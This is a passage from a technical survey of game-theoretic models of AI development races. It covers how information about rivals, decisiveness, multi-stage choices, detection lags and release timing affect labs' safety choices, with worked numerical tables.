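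### Averaging over unknown rivals

Athey's condition applies to a payoff averaged over all the rivals a player might face. That average can lack single crossing even if the payoff has it against every known rival. In Lee and Wilde's race, a lab always speeds up in response to a rival it knows to be faster. If the prize is 10, as before, and the lab thinks its rival is equally likely to have stopped or to be working at a rate of 1, its best rate is 1.62. If it learns that an active rival would work at a rate of 10 instead, its best rate falls to 1.38.

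The next table shows what the lab gains by raising its rate from 1.4 to 1.6.

| Rival's rate | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the higher rate | −0.121 | 0.162 | 0.102 |

The higher rate is better against either active rival, but the lower rate is better if the rival has stopped. A lab facing a rival with a rate of 10 has little chance of winning, so its choice of rate matters less in that case. It therefore gives more weight to the case in which the rival has stopped.

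Quah and Strulovici identify the condition that prevents such reversals, signed-ratio monotonicity. Where a choice brings a loss in one case and a gain in another, it requires that the loss never grow as a fraction of the gain as the variable of interest rises. In the example, that fraction rises from 0.75 to 1.19, so the average changes sign. For two payoff differences that each have single crossing, Quah and Strulovici prove that every weighted average also has single crossing if and only if signed-ratio monotonicity holds.

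Checking this for every combination of rivals would be laborious, but Athey gives a simpler test. The average keeps single crossing if the logarithm of the payoff has increasing differences in all choices and types, and the types are affiliated, which roughly means that a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely. For similar reasons, the lab in the example responds as expected if the active rival keeps its rate of 1 but becomes more likely. If the probability rises from 50 to 90 percent, the lab's best rate rises from 1.62 to 2.25. Knowing that a rival may be faster than a lab thought is therefore not enough to predict how the lab will react to the news.

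### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

A monotone equilibrium may rely on choices that make sense only if nobody makes a mistake. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, give the example of an auction in which one bidder's value for the object is between 0 and 5 and the other's is between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, the first always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Bidding 5 costs the first bidder nothing because it never wins. But if the second bidder might bid 0 by mistake, the first would do better to bid 0 too. Its bid of 5 is weakly dominated, meaning that another bid is never worse and sometimes better.

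He and colleagues ask when a monotone equilibrium exists in which each player's choice remains best even if its rivals occasionally choose something else by mistake. Single crossing and quasisupermodularity, the conditions behind the earlier theorems, don't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists. In their second counterexample, a player with a higher type finds the higher choice more attractive against one of the rival's actions and less attractive against the other. The two effects cancel exactly in the only monotone equilibrium, so every type of that player is indifferent. Even the smallest chance of a mistake by the rival makes higher types prefer the lower choice.

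Such an equilibrium does exist under the stronger conditions of increasing differences and supermodularity, at least if payoffs are continuous. As with added costs, uncertainty about rivals' capability can overturn a prediction based only on rankings, but not one based on the sizes of gains. The prediction that more capable teams aim for higher scores also survives this uncertainty, because it holds whatever their rivals do, even by mistake.

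### What happens when capability becomes public

In Armstrong and colleagues' third version, every team's capability is public. The most capable team wins with a safety of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It takes less care the closer the race is, so its own capability no longer predicts its safety. The next table gives the risk with two teams.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
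|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest in both rows. Making private information public raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, though Armstrong and colleagues emphasize the danger of too much information. When e = 1, the result for public information also depends on a weakly dominated choice by the weaker of two teams. That team takes no precautions, and loses nothing by this because it never wins, but its choice forces the leader to cut its own safety.

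Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep these payoffs for two states but add luck. Their contest is the difference form described earlier, with scores in place of speeds, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time when m = 5 and 88 percent when m = 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limit as m grows without bound, where any lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat luck as noise added to capability, which gives formulas for the first two information scenarios, and they solve the public one numerically.

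The case of two states that know they are equally capable shows how luck affects safety. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth se. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε half the time, so safety settles at the smaller of 2/(me) and 1. The next table uses e = 1 and μ = 1.

| Decisiveness, m | Risk if states know no capabilities | Risk if states know they are equal | Risk if states know the gap is 0.8 |
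|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 31% | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| No luck | 50% | 100% | 20% |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness always raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is already zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that the risk is higher when luck plays no part than when it decides almost everything. The last column shows why a stronger result is hard to get. With a wide capability gap, luck occasionally lets the less careful laggard win, and removing luck altogether prevents this.

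Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the first effect is larger only in very decisive races. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, they find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Assuming that luck can beat a small lead therefore overturns the earlier paper's warning about openness.

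However, the reversal seems to come from an error in the formula for private information. If both states were certain to have the same capability, there would be nothing to reveal, so safety should be the same under private and public information. With e = 1, it should be 2/m, but the formula gives about 1.39/m. The formula would be correct if a rival learned its luck before choosing its safety, but in the contest it chooses first. With m = 5 and the paper's other values, the formula gives a risk of about 40 percent under private information, slightly above the 39 percent under public information. Solving the contest numerically gives about 31 percent under private information. Private information is then safer, as in the first row of Armstrong and colleagues' results, even though the race is not very decisive.

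The two opposing effects don't depend on that formula. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate them with historical cases. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program without proving its claims, and the United States built missiles rapidly because it believed it was behind. The launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the race was close, and the United States sped up its satellite program. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, since many other things affected both decisions.

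The paper also covers the case where the loser's precautions affect the risk too, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own caution. With m = 5, e = 1, μ = 1 and unknown capabilities, the risk rises from 31 to 66 percent if the winner's and loser's safety count equally.

### The same news under complements and substitutes

Beliefs about a rival can also change without anyone's capability changing. In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives and Van Zandt study games with strategic complements in which a player gains more from a higher choice when its own type or its rivals' types are higher. They also assume that a player with a higher type expects its rivals to have higher types. The highest and lowest equilibria are then in monotone strategies. Both equilibria rise if players' beliefs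 shift toward higher types, meaning that the probability of a rival's type exceeding any given level never falls.

The theorem requires increasing differences in payoffs, not just in their logarithms. It therefore doesn't cover Lee and Wilde's race, where such a shift in beliefs about the rival's rate led a lab to slow down.

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, analyze a game that can have either complements or substitutes. Two countries each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action, which we can read as racing or holding back. Racing costs a country c, which only it knows. A country that races alone gains g, and a country that holds back alone loses d. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, its gain from racing is

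g − c + (d − g)p.

The choices are complements if d is larger than g, in which case the main motive for racing is fear of being left behind. They are substitutes if g is larger, and the main motive is then the chance to get ahead. In both cases, a country races if its cost is below some cutoff, which is a monotone strategy. The next table assumes costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10.

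| Chance that a country races | Complements (g = 2, d = 6) | Substitutes (g = 6, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium | 33% | 43% |
| If it thinks its rival will race with 80% probability | 52% | 28% |
| If both countries come to believe that a rival's cost is at most 8 | 40% | 40% |

A warning that the rival is probably racing makes a country more likely to race in the complements column and less likely in the substitutes column. In the last row, each country's actual costs of racing are unchanged, but each thinks its rival's costs are lower. Both then race more often with complements, as Vives and Van Zandt's theorem predicts, and less often with substitutes.

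Each version has only one equilibrium, because the countries are uncertain enough about each other's costs. With complements, some countries have such low costs that they race whatever they expect their rivals to do. Countries with slightly higher costs then race out of fear of them, and so on up the range of costs. Similar reasoning runs down from countries whose costs are so high that they never race. If costs vary enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, below which countries race. The earlier models with known payoffs could have both a racing and a restrained equilibrium.

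Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows Country A's cost and can send a public message before the countries choose. A hawkish extremist wants A to be aggressive and a dovish one wants A to be peaceful, but both want Country B to be peaceful. The message that affects the outcome makes B more aggressive, so an extremist sends it only if it also moves A in the direction the extremist wants. With strategic complements, A becomes more aggressive too, which only the hawkish extremist wants. With strategic substitutes, A backs down, which only the dovish extremist wants. In each case, the other kind of extremist can't influence the outcome.

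When actions are strategic complements, the possibility of a provocation makes conflict more likely even if no provocation occurs. The hawkish extremist provokes only when A is a moderate that would otherwise be peaceful but can be frightened into aggression. If no provocation comes, B can rule out those moderates, so it thinks A is more likely to be aggressive than it would without the extremist. B then becomes more aggressive, and so does A.

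## Two firms that adjust their speed over time

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses once. Real labs can change speed every month, and they see at least part of what their rivals have built. A lab that looks ahead therefore has to consider how its current speed will affect the race later. Even if speeds are strategic complements within every period, they may not be complements in the game as a whole.

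### How a lead can undo complementarity

Suppose two labs first choose whether to race or hold back on a new model, and then enter Lee and Wilde's race, in which each lab always speeds up when its rival does. If only one lab raced in the first stage, it attracts the best researchers and leads in the second. Research at speed h then costs the leader ½h² a year and the laggard 2h². If both labs made the same choice, they are level and each pays h². With a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1, as before, the later race is worth 5.24 to the leader, 1.75 to the laggard, and 3.27 to each lab if they are level.

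Racing in the first stage also lowers a lab's immediate payoff. Suppose the reduction is 1.8 if the lab races alone and 1.6 if both labs race, perhaps because customers object less to a lab's haste when its rival is also rushing. A lab that ignored the later race would therefore see the first-stage choices as complements.

| Gain from racing in the first stage | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
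| Immediate | −1.80 | −1.60 |
| In the later race | 1.97 | 1.52 |
| Total | 0.17 | −0.08 |

In total, a lab gains from racing only if its rival holds back. The labs' choices have become substitutes, and in the pure-strategy equilibria, one lab races and the other doesn't.

The reversal happens because getting ahead is worth more (1.97) than not falling behind (1.52). More generally, if a lab's later payoff is a function W of its lead, the cross partial of that payoff with respect to the two labs' early choices is −W″. The later payoff therefore pushes early choices toward substitutes where each extra step of lead is worth more than the last, and toward complements where it is worth less. In the example, the immediate complementarity would be the larger effect if the labs weighted the later race less than about 44 percent as much as the first stage.

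Vives and Vravosinos describe a similar reversal that Jun and Vives found in 2004 for two firms that compete in prices. If prices are costly to change, a higher price at one firm today leads its rival to charge more tomorrow. If production is costly to change, more production at one firm today leads its rival to produce less tomorrow, even though prices are complements within each period.

### When complementarity survives a sequence of choices

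In a game with several stages, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that remain best responses from every such situation onward, including those that never occur. Echenique's *Extensive-Form Games and Strategic Complementarities* (2004) extended the main result for one-shot supermodular games to these equilibria. If payoffs satisfy the ordinal complementarity conditions in every part of the game, the game has a highest and a lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium. But Echenique found that such games form "a very restrictive class".

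Feng and Sabarwal (2016), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2×2 Games*, measured how restrictive Echenique's conditions are in the smallest case, where two players each choose between two actions, twice. The set of games that meet the conditions has measure zero, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs would almost certainly fail them.

One of their examples shows why. A player's plan includes a second-stage action for the case where the player started low and its rival started high. Choosing the high action in that case raises the player's payoff from 5 to 13. But if the player starts high, that case never arises, and changing the plan for it leaves the payoff at 8. Quasisupermodularity fails because it requires a change that strictly raises the payoff when the player starts low to also strictly raise it when the player starts high. The failure occurs because a plan includes instructions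 for situations that other parts of the plan rule out.

Feng and Sabarwal therefore require only that each player's best response rise with the other's plan. Far more games qualify, and there is still a highest and a lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium. Even in this wider class, if every outcome has a different payoff, a player's best first action can depend on its rival's first action but not on what the rival plans to do later. This excludes games in which a lab slows down today only because its rival would otherwise race tomorrow.

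For longer games, economists usually look at Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state, such as each lab's capability. Vives (2006), in *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games*, which appeared as a journal article in 2009, gives conditions under which the early choices remain complements. With two stages, it is enough that:

- every pair of variables in a player's payoff, early or late, has increasing differences;
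- a player's payoff rises with each of its rivals' later choices, and at a growing rate;
- a rise in one early choice makes other early choices raise the later equilibrium choices by more.

The example with Lee and Wilde's race fails the first two conditions, because a rival's early racing makes a lab's later speed more expensive and a rival's later speed lowers the lab's payoff.

Curtat's 1996 conditions cover games with infinitely many periods and random changes in the state. According to Vives and Vravosinos's summary, the conditions require complementarity in each period's payoff and in the way the state changes. Higher actions must make higher states more likely, and each player must benefit from higher actions by its rivals and from a higher state. Another condition limits how strongly players react to one another. A race doesn't easily meet these conditions, because a lab benefits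 from its own capability and suffers from its rival's. If the action is slowness instead of speed, a lab benefits when its rival chooses a higher action, but its own accumulated slowness hurts it.

### Whether the leader keeps investing more

Even without complementarity, it is sometimes possible to predict which firm invests more. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, study firms that repeatedly invest in lower costs or better products. Their prediction compares the firms within one equilibrium, not one equilibrium before and after a policy. Apart from a technical condition on uniqueness, a leader invests at least as much as any firm behind it if:

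- a firm gains more from extra investment when it is further ahead, after allowing for the cost of that investment;
- it gains less when its rivals are further ahead or invest more;
- the firms differ only in how far they have progressed.

The first condition is plausible in many markets, because cutting unit cost by 1 is worth 60 to a firm that sells 60 units but only 40 to a firm that sells 40. The result holds for any number of firms, even though reversing one firm's scale turns substitutes into complements only when there are two. Athey and Schmutzler swap the positions of two firms and hold everyone else's investment fixed. The other firms care only about how far their rivals have progressed, not which rival is which, so the swap gives them no reason to change their investment. The problem then reduces to a game between two firms, where the reversal works.

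This argument applies to firms that care only about the current period and, with some extra conditions, to firms that fix their investment plans at the start. For firms that adjust their plans over time, Athey and Schmutzler show that the result holds with two firms, a limited number of periods and roughly quadratic payoffs. With more firms or more complicated responses, patient firms may behave differently, for example because each invests partly to influence what a third will do later. A laggard may also invest more than the leader if a new technology makes past experience useless, because the laggard then makes more progress for the same money.

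### Racing and pacing with a shared disaster

The leader has a reason to stop investing when a disaster would hurt both firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose speeds between 0 and 1 at every moment, whereas the states in Stafford and colleagues' model choose only when to deploy. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g < 1.

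There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, both face a hazard rate that depends on how far the more capable firm has gone past it, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing above the threshold therefore doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up. Development itself costs nothing. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns

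e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

a year, where α is larger than β. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two Markov strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on its position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best given that its rival is racing. It may pause at once, race a little further and then pause, or never stop.
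- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.

So when pacing works, the follower may go at full speed while the leader stands still. Someone who saw the follower racing could easily conclude that restraint had failed. The follower has another reason to hurry, because if it were slower, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so.

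### Three regions

The simplest case has a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh convert a hazard that grows with distance into an equivalent constant one. Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year, but both face the hazard λ. If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), each firm earns more when both race than when both pace. Either firm can then break away from joint pacing and earn at least as much as in a joint race, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing from that position can't be an equilibrium outcome.

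Suppose one firm is ahead, on the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader briefly slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard λ while it is slow, but it permanently loses capability that would have added (1 − g)α to its profit growth. If λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to slow down, so the racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both strategies are equilibria. The gap between the cutoffs comes from β, because a firm benefits from its rival's slowdown when both slow together but not when it slows alone.

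The next table uses α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.75, which put the cutoffs at 5 and 10 percent a year. The firms start level with each other and on the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria | Ten-year risk if they race | Ten-year risk if they pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Racing only | 33% | not sustainable |
| 6% a year | Both | 45% | 0% |
| 12% a year | Pacing only | not an equilibrium | 0% |

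With a hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 0.3, joint pacing is worth 6.67 times a firm's current yearly profit, and joint racing is worth 6.25. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A firm that moved at the threshold's speed while its rival raced forever would get only 3.85. Slowing down wouldn't reduce the danger either, because the rival's capability would determine the hazard.

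Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the same slowdown succeeds or fails depending on the rival's strategy. A firm with a small lead waits on the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both remain safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, waiting provides only a short period of safety, and the leader loses its advantage. In that case waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. A model of a unilateral slowdown therefore has to specify what the rival will do after it catches up, as well as how it responds today.

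Pacing also has to start early enough. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 6 percent, two level firms pause only if they are less than about 0.24 units above the threshold, or roughly three months of development at full speed. If they are further above it, they would lose too much growth and remain in danger for too long while waiting for safety, so they race forever even under the pacing strategy. With a hazard of 12 percent, the limit is about 1.2 units.

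### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate each favor pacing. None of these changes can stop pacing from being an equilibrium or make racing become one. With a hazard of 6 percent, for example, only racing is an equilibrium when safety advances at 50 percent of its maximum speed, both strategies are equilibria at 75 percent, and only pacing is an equilibrium at 90 percent.

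This differs from the result for supermodular games, where the highest and lowest equilibria move in a known direction. Here the boundaries move, but between them the model does not determine which equilibrium the firms play. If safety progress rises from 50 to 75 percent of the maximum speed, pacing becomes possible, but firms that have always raced may keep racing.

The effect of a change in the hazard on total risk depends on whether the firms begin in the racing or the pacing equilibrium. If the hazard rises from 6 to 8 percent a year and the firms keep racing, the ten-year risk rises from 45 to 55 percent, even though a higher hazard favors pacing. If the hazard falls from 6 to 4 percent, the risk falls from 45 to 33 percent for firms that were already racing, but rises from zero to 33 percent for firms that were pacing, because they start racing.

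With a constant hazard, both cutoffs shrink to zero as safety progress approaches the maximum speed, so fast enough safety research always ends the racing equilibrium. It need not if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows with the distance above it. When safety progress is close to the maximum speed, racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly, so the danger of racing shrinks along with its reward.

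Suppose each unit of capability above the threshold adds a fixed amount to the yearly hazard, with α, β and the discount rate unchanged. Racing is an equilibrium if that amount is at most about 17 percentage points when safety advances at half the maximum speed, or about 7 points when it advances at 90 percent of the maximum. This limit never falls below 4 points, however close safety comes to the maximum speed. The discount rate affects the limit because a more patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards late in a race. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

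Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing from the threshold if and only if it gives each of them a higher payoff than a joint race. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. This threat keeps both firms slow, so a policy that made it impossible to resume racing could also remove their reason for restraint.

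### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

That threat works only if firms notice a departure. In another version of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and keeps it even if its rival then races too. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

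Using the earlier numbers with g = 0.75, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing remains an equilibrium:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% a year | 0.7 years |
| 6% a year | 1.4 years |
| 8% a year | 5.6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Pacing works at any lag |

These lengths are only illustrative. If profits, discounting and danger all changed five times as fast, each lag would have to be a fifth as long. But shorter lags clearly make pacing easier to sustain, which supports letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, report on progress inside the labs before deployment. Greater transparency doesn't guarantee restraint, because in this version a joint race is an equilibrium outcome at every lag, even those short enough for pacing to work.

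### Rushing a release or waiting to learn from a rival

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how dangerous each level of capability is. Firms that don't know this can also learn from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each release a system now or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system in the next period, but it still pays for the harm done in the first. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

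Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A firm that serves the whole market for one period earns 1 if its system is safe and loses 1 if it is unsafe. If both firms release at once, they share the profit or the loss equally. Payoffs in the two periods count equally. The next table shows the gain from releasing now instead of waiting.

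| First mover's market share | Unsafe systems that tests detect | Gain if rival waits | Gain if rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.121 | −0.005 | One releases, one waits |
| 60% | 100% | −0.055 | −0.005 | Both wait |
| 70% | 60% | 0.166 | 0.040 | Both release |
| 70% | 100% | −0.010 | 0.040 | Both release or both wait |

When tests are weak, early releases are substitutes, because a firm that waits lets its rival take the risk and learns from the outcome whether its own system is safe. When tests are perfect, a firm learns nothing more from its rival's release. Early releases are then complements, because a firm that joins its rival bears only half the expected first-period loss and avoids being the late entrant. In the last row, both firms would earn more by waiting, yet each releases if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom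 driven by fear of missing out.

A larger first-mover advantage makes an early release more attractive whatever the rival does, and a higher chance that the system is unsafe makes it less attractive. In the cases Choi and colleagues analyze with equal weight on both periods, better tests never make an early release more attractive. Greater similarity between the systems strengthens a firm's incentive to match a rival's early release if the firm's own tests are informative enough for it to enter later even after the rival's system has failed. Otherwise, greater similarity weakens that incentive.

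Competition can also lead to less early release than would be best for the firms. When tests are weak and danger is likely, each firm may wait for the other to experiment, even though their joint profit would be higher if at least one went ahead. The public's interest may differ, because firms bear only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues find that it is best for the public if both wait, when the harm is large enough and later payoffs don't count for much more than early ones.

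All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If the first failure could be a disaster that ends both firms' business, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would have much less to gain by waiting to learn from its rival's mistake.
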